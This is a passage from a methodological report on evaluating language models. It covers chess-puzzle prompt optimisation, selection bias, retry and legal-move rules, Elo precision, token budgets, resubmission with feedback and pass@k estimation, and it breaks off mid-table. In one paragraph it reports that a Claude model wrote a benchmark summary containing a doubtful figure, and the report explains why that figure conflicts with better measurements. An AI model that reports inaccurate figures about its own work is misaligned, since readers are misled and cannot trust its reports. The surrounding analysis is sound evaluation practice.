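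| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | 14.5 | yes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | 28.9 | no |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | 10.6 | no |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | 5.0 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 (GEPA) | 23.2 | no |

Only Flash Lite gained much from prompt optimisation. It started more than five points behind Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both, so a buyer comparing the three would choose a different model under the original prompt than under each model's best prompt. No optimiser improved Luna's score, and BFS lowered it by 8.5 points, more than any optimiser raised any model's score. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser found nothing better than the original prompt.

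One of the SIMBA prompts behind Flash Lite's gain is the original instruction, unchanged, followed by three solved positions. This fits Dynomight's result with three examples on GPT-4o, but the solved examples that BFS added hurt Luna. Some of Flash Lite's gain may come from better formatting rather than better chess, since about 5% of its answers to the original prompt were illegal or badly formatted.

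The gains came mostly from puzzles rated below 2200, and Qwen got slightly worse on those rated between 1400 and 1600 even though its total rose. On longer puzzles, the models found more of the individual moves after optimisation but rarely solved a whole puzzle.

The smaller gains in the table are uncertain. DeepSeek's improvement of 1.8 points is ten puzzles out of 559. Lesort and colleagues tested significance by comparing three runs with three runs on the same puzzles, which measures how much the result varies between runs but not how much it would change with different puzzles. If DeepSeek solved 40 puzzles only with the new prompt and 30 only with the old one, the standard error of the difference would be about √70/559, or 1.5 points, nearly as large as the gain. Lesort and colleagues also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. Still, 14 of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser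 showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about two, so the improvements are unlikely to be all noise.

The optimisers also didn't change the input format. Every prompt used FEN, because early trials had suggested that it worked well. The study therefore can't show whether a full game record would have helped any of these models more than a better instruction did.

### Whether a better prompt helps elsewhere

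Lesort and colleagues also gave prompts optimised for one model to the others. Of 49 pairings, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the biggest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev, a model that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven others. With Jev's prompt, DeepSeek scored 17.6%, higher than with any prompt the six optimisers produced for DeepSeek directly.

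According to Lesort and colleagues, in earlier experiments outside chess, prompts optimised on small models often worked on larger ones, while prompts from large models did worse on small ones. In chess, this pattern appeared in only a few cases. Tuning a prompt on one model and then using it to compare several is therefore risky, but prompts from other models are worth including among the candidates.

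Better puzzle scores didn't clearly lead to better play, either. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played from ten starting positions against Stockfish, three times with the old prompt and three times with the new one. Each game lasted at most ten model moves. Mean regret fell slightly for all three models, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The averages are hard to interpret because of how the engine scores checkmate. With the old prompt, DeepSeek's mean regret was about 4,600 centipawns, equivalent to losing five queens on every move, while its median was 47. With the new prompt, the median fell to 33, and the number of games DeepSeek lost by checkmate fell from nine to six out of 30. Qwen's checkmate losses fell from 14 to nine. These changes are in the right direction, and 30 short games are too few to rule out a real improvement. But a puzzle always contains a winning idea,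 while most positions in a game don't, so there was no strong reason to expect the whole gain to carry over from puzzles to games. An evaluator who wants to measure how well a model plays games should choose the prompt using positions from games.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Trying many prompts creates a statistical problem even if the evaluator does everything else correctly. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 100 items each, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone will make some scores higher than others. The standard error of each score is

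√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best prompt will therefore look like about 59%, although it is no better than the rest. An evaluator who compares it with an ordinary prompt at 50% will report an elicitation gap of nine points that doesn't exist.

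More generally, if k prompts all have true accuracy p and the evaluator tests each on n items, the expected score of the best one is roughly

p + cₖ √(p(1 − p)/n),

where cₖ is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For p = 50% this gives:

| Prompts tried | 100 items | 559 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.9% | 53.0% |
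| 100 | 62.5% | 55.3% | 54.0% |

Researchers usually test all the prompts on the same items, so an easy set raises every score and the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the false gain from 20 prompts on 100 items drops from 9.3 points to 6.6, which is still larger than most of the gains that Lesort and colleagues found.

The problem remains even when some prompts really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 50% with a standard deviation of three points. The winner will then score about 61% on average, but its true accuracy will be about 53%. It is better than the average prompt, but its score overstates the advantage by a factor of nearly four.

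The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its score on a held-out set. In the first example, the winner would then score about 50% on average, as it should. Rerunning the winning prompt on the original items doesn't help much, because a prompt that happened to suit those items will suit them again.

Lesort and colleagues kept their test puzzles out of the optimisers' search, so each optimiser's score, taken alone, is free of this error. But for the transfer experiment they picked, for each model, the prompt with the highest score in a single run on the test puzzles, out of up to 18 runs. For GPT-4o Mini they chose a COPRO prompt, although SIMBA had the higher average. They then ran the chosen prompts three more times on the same 559 puzzles, so the gains on the models the prompts were chosen for are probably somewhat too high. The results on other models are more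 trustworthy, since those models' scores were not used to choose the prompts.

### A procedure for testing prompts

The evaluator should split the items into a tuning set and a held-out set before writing any prompts. Related items, such as two positions from one chess game, should go in the same set. The unmodified prompt should stay among the candidates throughout, because Luna's results show that sometimes nothing beats it.

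Evaluators should test the structure of the input before its wording. For chess, that means trying a PGN record, a bare move list and a FEN string, putting the game in one message or spreading it over several, adding a few solved examples, and having the model repeat the game before it answers. They should also try a completion version of the model if the developer offers one. In other fields, the equivalent choices might be whether a table goes in as text or as a spreadsheet file, or whether a long document comes before or after the question. Structure comes first because there are few options to test and a poor choice can hide an ability that rewording won't reveal. The evidence for this order comes mainly from GPT-3.5, and newer models may be less sensitive to format, but testing half a dozen structures takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway.

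At this stage it helps to read a sample of the failures and sort them into answers the grader couldn't parse, illegal moves, and legal moves that were wrong. If many answers couldn't be parsed, the evaluator should fix the answer format first, because otherwise the comparison between prompts will mostly measure formatting.

Wording is worth working on only after that, whether by hand or with an optimiser, and only with the tuning items. Evaluators should also count every prompt they try, including the ones they abandon early, because the size of the selection error depends on that number.

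Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 chess positions and a limit of 10,000 calls to the model. The evaluator holds out 500 positions and uses the other 500 for tuning. Testing eight structures on 200 of the tuning positions takes 1,600 calls, and testing the best two on the other 300 takes 600 more. Testing ten wordings of the better structure on all 500 tuning positions takes 5,000. Comparing the best wording with the original prompt on the held-out positions takes another 1,000. The total is 8,200 calls, which leaves enough to repeat the final comparison once.

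If the two prompts give different results on a fifth of the held-out positions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about two points. This test can reliably detect an improvement the size of Flash Lite's but not one the size of DeepSeek's. An evaluator who needs to measure smaller differences should collect more held-out positions before trying more prompts. After seeing the held-out score, the evaluator shouldn't adjust the prompt to improve it, because that would make the held-out set part of the tuning set.

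## Setting the rules for retries and assistance in chess games

A model has to produce forty or more moves in a whole chess game, compared with a handful in a puzzle, and under strict rules a single illegal move loses the game. Besides choosing the prompt, an evaluator therefore has to decide what the model sees each turn, whether it gets a list of the legal moves, how many retries it gets after an illegal move, and what happens when they run out. The reasoning setting, the opponent and the number of games also matter.

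Two benchmarks from 2025 handle these questions differently. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that picks moves at random, and then tested the best ones against a chess engine. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play one another, a random player and Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur.

| Rule | LLM Chess | ChessArena |
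|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The board, if it asks; no earlier moves | The position in FEN and the last ten moves (in Blindfold mode, only the moves) |
| Legal moves | Listed if the model asks | Listed in some runs, withheld in others |
| After a bad answer | Three attempts at each step of a conversation, ten steps per move | Five retries |
| When attempts run out | Loss | Loss |
| Games | About 30 per condition | About 30 for a stable rating |

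Some of these details determine whether a model can work out the legal moves. The default board in LLM Chess is a diagram of chess symbols, which doesn't show whether a king may still castle or whether a pawn may capture en passant. A model that doesn't request the list of legal moves has to guess whether those moves are allowed. ChessArena includes the last ten moves because games without them often ended in a draw by repetition. Without the earlier moves, a model can't tell which positions would be repeats.

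### How much a retry is worth

Let q be the chance that an attempt is illegal, r the number of retries and n the number of moves in the game. If attempts are independent, a model fails on a move only when all r + 1 attempts are illegal, so the chance of finishing the game without a forfeit is

(1 − q^(r+1))^n.

The part in brackets is pass@k for a single move, with k = r + 1. For a game of 40 moves the formula gives:

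| Illegal attempts | No retry | One retry | Two retries | Three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 13% | 90% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 0.001% | 8% | 53% | 86% |

If 5% of a model's attempted moves are illegal, it forfeits nearly every game when no retries are allowed and almost none when two are. A forfeit rate is therefore almost meaningless unless the evaluator also reports the number of retries. Retries can also hide differences between models, since illegal-move rates of 1% and 5% lead to very different forfeit rates without retries but look the same with two.

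Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that has lost track of a bishop will probably propose another move based on the same mistake. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and both benchmarks set it low where they could (0.3 in LLM Chess, 0.2 in ChessArena), which makes a second attempt from a similar prompt more likely to resemble the first. Suppose a model makes 5% illegal moves on first attempts, but half of its retries after a mistake are also illegal. With one retry, it finishes 36% of games without a forfeit, compared with 90% if attempts were independent. With two retries, it finishes 60%.

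Models also make illegal moves more often in some kinds of positions than in others. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for one move in each of 1,500 positions. A third were well-known opening positions, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off, gave an illegal answer in 2.2% of the first group, 17% of the second and 72% of the third. An average error rate over a whole game doesn't show such differences. A model that makes no errors on 30 moves and has a 20% error rate on the other ten averages 5%, but with one retry per move it gets through only 66% of games.

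In the 2025 launch tournament of Kaggle Game Arena, where language models compete at games, each model had four attempts per move before it forfeited, according to *Deep Research Report*, a secondary summary whose details need checking. The same summary reports that Kimi K2 lost all four games to OpenAI's o3 within eight moves because it couldn't produce legal moves. If each of Kimi's attempts had independently had a 25% chance of being illegal, the chance of four such early forfeits would have been about one in a million. Either its error rate was far higher than 25% or it kept making the same mistakes.

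The evaluator can log every attempt and report how often the first attempt is illegal and how often a retry is illegal. The report should also include the text of the error message. In LLM Chess, the message after an illegal move contains the full position in FEN, including castling rights, so a model on its second attempt has information it may have lacked on its first.

### Forfeits, random moves and unreadable answers

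A forfeit rule follows the spirit of chess, but it lets one kind of failure outweigh all the others. In LLM Chess, 72% of the games played by models without special reasoning training ended because the model broke the rules of the test, compared with 24% for reasoning models. These averages leave out the 35 models that never finished a game. In a later breakdown, Kolasani and colleagues found that only 38% of the mistakes were illegal chess moves. The other 62% were answers the software couldn't recognise as one of the permitted actions.

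They also showed how much of a model's chess skill such failures can hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing alone, completed 74% of its games against the random player and scored 42%, with a draw counting as half a win. When other models that were better at following instructions also proposed answers, and one of them wrote the final reply, every game reached a natural end and the score rose to 79%. The other models seem to have added little chess skill, since ensembles of only non-reasoning models won no games.

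The alternative is to play a random legal move for the model and continue the game. In a forum discussion of Dynomight's 2024 tests, snowwrestler, og_kalu and IanCal mention that Dynomight did this after ten failed tries. This rule lets the evaluator see how the model plays the rest of the game. But the model no longer chooses all of its moves, and one that chooses worse than randomly would benefit from failing. Evaluators who use this rule should report the number of substituted moves beside the score.

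Under either rule, answers that aren't valid chess notation can inflate the illegal-move rate. Pleiss and colleagues counted them as illegal moves, and they made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers. Its total illegal rate over the three kinds of position was about 30%, so nearly half of its "illegal moves" were invalid notation. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs a chess-puzzle benchmark, changed its scaffold to deal with a related problem. The new version prompts a model to continue if it stops without submitting a move. It also shows the model its remaining token budget and provides a submission tool.

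The choice of rule also affects what spectators conclude. The Spectator reported that most games in the Kaggle tournament ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, while *Deep Research Report* describes only one of the four quarter-finals as having more checkmates than forfeits. Both can be right if the weakest models were eliminated early. These rules and results date from the launch in August 2025, and later Game Arena results should be read with the rules in force at the time.

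### Listing the legal moves

Giving a model a list of legal moves changes its illegal-move rate more than almost any other rule. Liu and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions from ChessArena games, once with the list and once without. They counted how often the chosen move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's top three. All the models below were allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
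|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |

A player that picks legal moves at random finds a top-three move 14.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B could hardly make a legal move without the list of legal moves, and with it the model plays only about as well as that random player.

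GPT-4.1, Gemini and o3 each picked a top move about three points less often with the list. The standard error of each drop is around two points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so no single drop is convincing. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop when it had to answer without reasoning first, which makes noise a less likely explanation for that model.

The list of legal moves still appears to help in whole games. Five combinations of model and play mode appear on the main ChessArena leaderboard both with and without the list, and all five earned a higher rating with it, by between 37 and 203 points. GPT-4.1 gained 63 points. Running out of retries loses the game, which is worse for a model than choosing a slightly weaker move.

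LLM Chess varied both whether the model got help and how it got that help. The scores below are from 30 games per condition against the random player, with both models at low reasoning.

| Rule | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default: board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
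| Default, but with the board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Default, plus all previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

o4-mini gained 23 points when the same information came in the prompt and the model no longer had to ask for it. An evaluator who reports only that "legal moves were available" leaves out a difference of that size.

Removing the list of legal moves lowered both models' scores when the board was given as a FEN string in both conditions. o4-mini fell from 95.0% to 86.7% and Grok from 63.3% to 36.7%. Grok's fall is too large to put down to chance, but o4-mini's could be due to chance. Kolasani and colleagues make this comparison in their appendix, but their main text describes removing the list as a gain of about ten points for o4-mini. That gain is measured from the 73.3% o4-mini scored with a diagram, so it includes the effect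 of switching to FEN, which they did because a model without the list needs to know the castling rights.

### Two conflicting claims about the list

*ChessBench* (2026), a six-page document on a York University website, reports the largest gain from such a list, claiming that it raised Claude Opus's legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. The byline is "Claude.ai", and *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) explains that a Claude model wrote the summary, including this figure, after initially disputing the post's argument. The document does not give the prompt, the number of positions, the retry rule or the version of Opus.

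The figure also fits badly with measurements whose method is known. Without giving Claude Opus 4.6 a list of moves, Pleiss and colleagues got legal answers in 98% of opening positions and in 28% even of positions with randomly scattered pieces. A model that fails 27% of the time when it only has to copy a move from a list is probably getting the answer format wrong. Evaluators shouldn't rely on the claim. Qwen3-8B's rise from 9.8% to 96.2% is much better evidence that such jumps happen.

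Dynomight found the opposite for the models of 2024, which played worse when given a list of legal moves. Both findings can be true, because one is about how often a move is legal and the other is about how well the model plays. If Dynomight again allowed ten tries per move, the retries had already prevented most of the harm from illegal moves, so the list could add little. Retries and lists are partly substitutes, so an evaluator who tests one should report how much of the other was in place.

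The list may also hurt play. It includes every bad move along with the good ones, and it separates the game record from the answer, which matters for a model that plays best when continuing a record. The list has these drawbacks and no benefit for a model that already plays legally, such as the old completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which hardly ever broke the rules. Newer models that reason before they answer can use the list to check a move they have already thought of, which may be why o3 lost so little.

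None of these studies separates the explanations. A direct test would run the same positions with and without the list, and with and without retries, and score both legality and move quality in all four conditions.

### The reasoning setting

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal and at moderate reasoning on their 1,500 positions, with no list of legal moves and no retries. They measured regret in centipawns, capped it at 1,000 and scored every illegal move as 1,000. At moderate reasoning, mean regret fell from about 51 to 12 in the known openings, from about 490 to 72 in the positions reached by random moves, and from about 850 to 299 in the scattered ones. Much of the improvement came from avoiding illegal moves.

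At moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per position in the openings, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 in the scattered positions. An opponent that moves at random is weak, but it also takes the game into less familiar positions, so a token limit that seems ample in the opening may cut the model off later.

In LLM Chess, o4-mini scored 71% against an opponent that plays random moves at low reasoning, 84% at medium and 96% at high, using about 680, 2,200 and 5,700 tokens per move. With the board and the legal moves included in the prompt, it scored about 97% at low reasoning. This rule change requires almost no extra resources, yet it improved the score about as much as using eight times the tokens, at least against an opponent so weak that both scores are close to the maximum.

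Longer reasoning also runs into time limits. Some of OpenAI's models failed to answer within ten minutes, more often at higher reasoning settings. Kolasani and colleagues dropped those games from the results against the random player but counted them as losses against the engine. Either rule is defensible, but using both means that the two sets of results measure slightly different things.

### What a rating means

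Saplin, one of the developers of LLM Chess, presents the random opponent as the easiest test for a model trained on the whole Internet. Games against this opponent mostly test whether a model can finish a game and deliver checkmate. GPT-4o drew 87% of its games, all by reaching the move limit. Stronger models need a stronger opponent, and their results are usually summarised as an Elo rating.

Under the Elo formula, a player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated Rₒ of

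E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400)).

A score s corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). Equal players score 50%, and a player rated 100 points higher scores about 64%.

The formula determines only the differences between players' ratings, so the ratings themselves depend on the scale the evaluator uses. ChessArena starts every player at 1500, and its random player ended up at 1524. LLM Chess bases its scale on the ratings of its engine, Dragon 1, which are estimates on the Chess.com scale, and its random player is rated −122. The model o3 is rated 1948 in ChessArena and, at low reasoning effort, 758 in LLM Chess. These two ratings can't be compared with each other or with a human tournament rating.

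A single rating may also be a poor summary of the games. o3 scored 82% against Dragon's weakest level, rated 250, and 72% against a level rated 750. For a player with o3's rating who always plays Black, the Elo formula predicts about 94% and 46%. Losses by timeout could explain the shortfall against the weakest level, because they occur however weak the opponent is. Dragon's levels may also differ less in strength than in rating.

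### How many games

Suppose a model wins 60 of 100 games and loses 40, with no draws. Its rating advantage is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. The standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. In rating points that is roughly +3 to +144, so 100 games are barely enough to show that the model is the better player.

Comparing two rules takes more games. If a model plays n games under each rule against an opponent of about its own strength, with no draws, the standard error of the rating difference is about 491/√n points. That is 90 points with 30 games per rule and 49 with 100. A 95% interval of ±35 points takes about 760 games per rule. If half the games are drawn, the same precision takes about half as many games, because draws reduce the variance of the score.

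A game gives the most information when the players are equally strong, because the information is proportional to E(1 − E). By that measure, one game against an equal gave Kolasani and colleagues as much information about o3 as four against Dragon's weakest level. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues paired models with similar ratings, which let a new model reach a usable rating in about 30 games. But they didn't let any player's rating deviation (the standard error in their system) fall below 50 points, so their 95% intervals are always at least 196 points wide. GPT-4.1's 63-point gain from the list is much smaller than that, even though the model played 182 games with the list and 106 without.

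The games also have to differ from one another. If the engine always plays the same move in a given position and the model runs at a low temperature, a hundred games may contain only a few distinct ones. Kolasani and colleagues played two levels of their engine against each other 1,000 times and confirmed that the games varied. Their models always played Black, so they added 35 points to compensate. ChessArena alternated colours, which needs no correction.

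Small gains from assistance take many games to detect from results, but fewer if the evaluator measures them move by move. A hundred games of 40 moves contain 4,000 first attempts. At a 5% illegal rate, the standard error is about a third of a percentage point, or somewhat more because mistakes cluster within games. The evaluator can use the count of illegal first attempts and the regret on legal moves to choose the rules, and keep the long run of games for the one or two comparisons where the game's result matters.

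## Varying token budgets, repeated submissions and parallel attempts

A retry in chess lets the model try a single move again. On longer tasks, an evaluator can raise the token budget, accept several submissions in one run, or start the whole task again in a new run. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three on the same tasks in June 2026. How much each one helps depends heavily on the task and on whether anyone can tell which of several answers is right.

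### One protocol for six models

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The six models ran in the same ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Who or what checks the answer | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (jobs on a command line) | 86 | Software tests | 10 million |
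| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | Software tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 | A program | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Another language model | 5 million |
| HealthBench, hard subset | 100 | Another language model, with doctors' criteria | 10 million |

Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with oracle feedback, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. McFadyen and colleagues also reused their institute's results from two security tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The caps for these tests were 50 million and 100 million tokens. Ten models took the exercises and five took The Last Ones, always with feedback.

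These budgets allow less new work than their size suggests, because they count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every call. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, most of which are presumably text the model had already seen.

A run allowed up to 999 submissions. Without feedback, the model got the reply "Your answer has been saved" whether its answer was right or wrong. With oracle feedback, the run ended at the first correct submission. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the model learned how many points it had earned. In both conditions, a further message invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. To prevent endless loops, GPT-4o mini compared the submissions whenever the model had made three or more in a row, and the run ended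 if they all meant the same thing.

### Building an inference scaling curve

An inference scaling curve plots the score against the tokens used at test time. To draw one, the evaluator needs the final score sᵢ of each run i and the token count κᵢ at which the run first reached that score. On a task marked right or wrong, sᵢ is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Each run contributes a step,

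Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve is the average of the steps over all N runs:

y(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose a model attempts one task five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three runs first succeed at 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and two never succeed. The curve of success rate against token budget is 0% up to 0.4 million tokens, 20% from there to 1.5 million, 40% from there to 6 million, and 60% from there to the cap.

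If the model doesn't know its budget, the evaluator doesn't need separate runs for a budget of 1 million tokens, since the first million tokens of a longer run would have been the same. But in a scaffold that displays the remaining tokens, as Epoch AI's does, a model with a small budget may submit earlier, so the evaluator has to test small budgets directly.

To judge whether more tokens would still help, McFadyen and colleagues computed the slope at the cap from the last doubling of the budget:

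g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If 500 runs score 58% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points. In the five-run example, g is (60 − 40)/0.301, or about 66 points, because a single run happened to succeed late.

McFadyen and colleagues called growth weak if g was below 1, which corresponds to 0.3 points in the last doubling. That is a low threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one run is worth 0.2 points, so two late successes in 500 runs are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough. An evaluator deciding whether to buy a larger budget should therefore look at the size of g and its sampling error.

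The curve also can't fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. This method therefore can't detect tasks on which longer runs hurt performance.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their cap with that at the largest budget commonly used in published tests. The gains below are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

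| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The flat result on HealthBench is convincing for this protocol, since using 625 times as many tokens raised the score by a third of a point. McFadyen and colleagues can't say why. The questions may depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, the judge may not give better answers higher scores, or the scaffold may be poorly suited to the task.

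TerminalBench looks nearly as flat only because its usual budget is so close to the cap. Its scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. That rate is rough because it comes from a narrow range, but all six models were still improving at the cap. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is also generous, since it is equivalent to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours. Half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less, so the gap between common practice and the cap is probably well above 1.3 points.

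The large gains vary a lot between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A test with a fixed budget of 1 million tokens would therefore underestimate the newest models' performance the most. But 11.7 points on twelve problems is only about one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

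A flat curve can also reflect either weak or strong performance. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had both stopped improving by the cap. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

### Several submissions in one run

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of resubmission as the share of runs with at least one correct submission minus the share whose first submission was correct.

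| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Scores with and without feedback start out about the same because the first submission comes before any feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from roughly 24% to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on that benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

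Feedback seems to work mainly by showing the model that its answer is wrong, which prompts it to keep searching for another. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, so feedback didn't simply lead the model to the answer faster.

Hardly anyone who asks an expert-level question has the answer key, so the 25.2-point gain doesn't describe what a user would get. The 9.3-point gain without feedback also overstates that benefit. If the correct answer is 15 and a model answers 12, then 15, then 18, it gets full credit without identifying 15 as correct, even though it went on to give a different answer. A user who received all three answers would still have to choose between them.

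Counting only the last submission instead of the best lowered scores most on HealthBench and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model that had found a working change to the software kept it, so the 12.7 points gained there without feedback are real self-correction that would benefit a user. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. An evaluator can run the same check with little extra work by saving every submission and scoring the first, the last and the best.

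Another problem is that some of HealthBench's gain from resubmission is probably judging error. McFadyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's scores with those of two stronger judges, on submissions where the stronger judges agreed. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1, and no consistent direction. A run gets credit for its best submission, so these errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do. If a model submits three equally good answers and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.2 too high on average, for the same reason that the best of twenty prompts looks better than it is. The effect is smaller if errors on the same question are correlated, as they probably are.

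### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The formula for separate runs of the same task, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, uses the true success rate p, which an evaluator has to estimate. Substituting the observed rate for p gives a result that is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias. The evaluator runs the task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes c. Then

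pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures.

With three successes in ten runs, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five runs. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832.

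Success rates differ between tasks, so the evaluator has to compute the chance that at least one sample succeeds for each task separately, then average over tasks. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had a 28.8% success rate, 100 samples would solve practically all of them. On one problem printed in the paper, each sample succeeds with probability 0.005, so the chance that at least one of 100 samples succeeds is only 39%.

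Making n much larger than k also helps. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. If n equals k, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1, and one lucky run is enough to make it 1. McFadyen and colleagues reported pass@10 from ten runs per task, so their figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one run.

The best sampling temperature also changes with k. For one of the smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, since varied attempts are more useful when only one of many has to succeed. An evaluator who uses the same temperature for both sample counts will underestimate the model's performance at one of them.

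### When pass@k matches real use

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the tests picks the sample. They measured how much the oracle contributes, using a version of Codex with extra training on short functions. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% if the evaluator used the hidden tests to pick one, but only 44.5% if the evaluator picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability.

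Pass@k describes real use if the user has a reliable checker, such as a thorough set of tests, and failed attempts have minor consequences. In chess, a simple program can check that a move is legal, but checking that it is the best move requires an engine, and a player who has an engine doesn't need the language model.

When failures have serious consequences, the chance that all k attempts succeed is more useful than the chance that at least one does. For c successes in n runs, it is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With three successes in ten runs, the chance that two attempts both succeed is 3/45, or about 7%. A company that lets a model issue refunds should care more about that figure than about the 53% chance that at least one of the two succeeds.

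### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens has to decide how to divide them among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the total budget equals the cap, and the total budget at which ten runs start to solve more tasks than one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs overtake at |
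|---|---|---|---|
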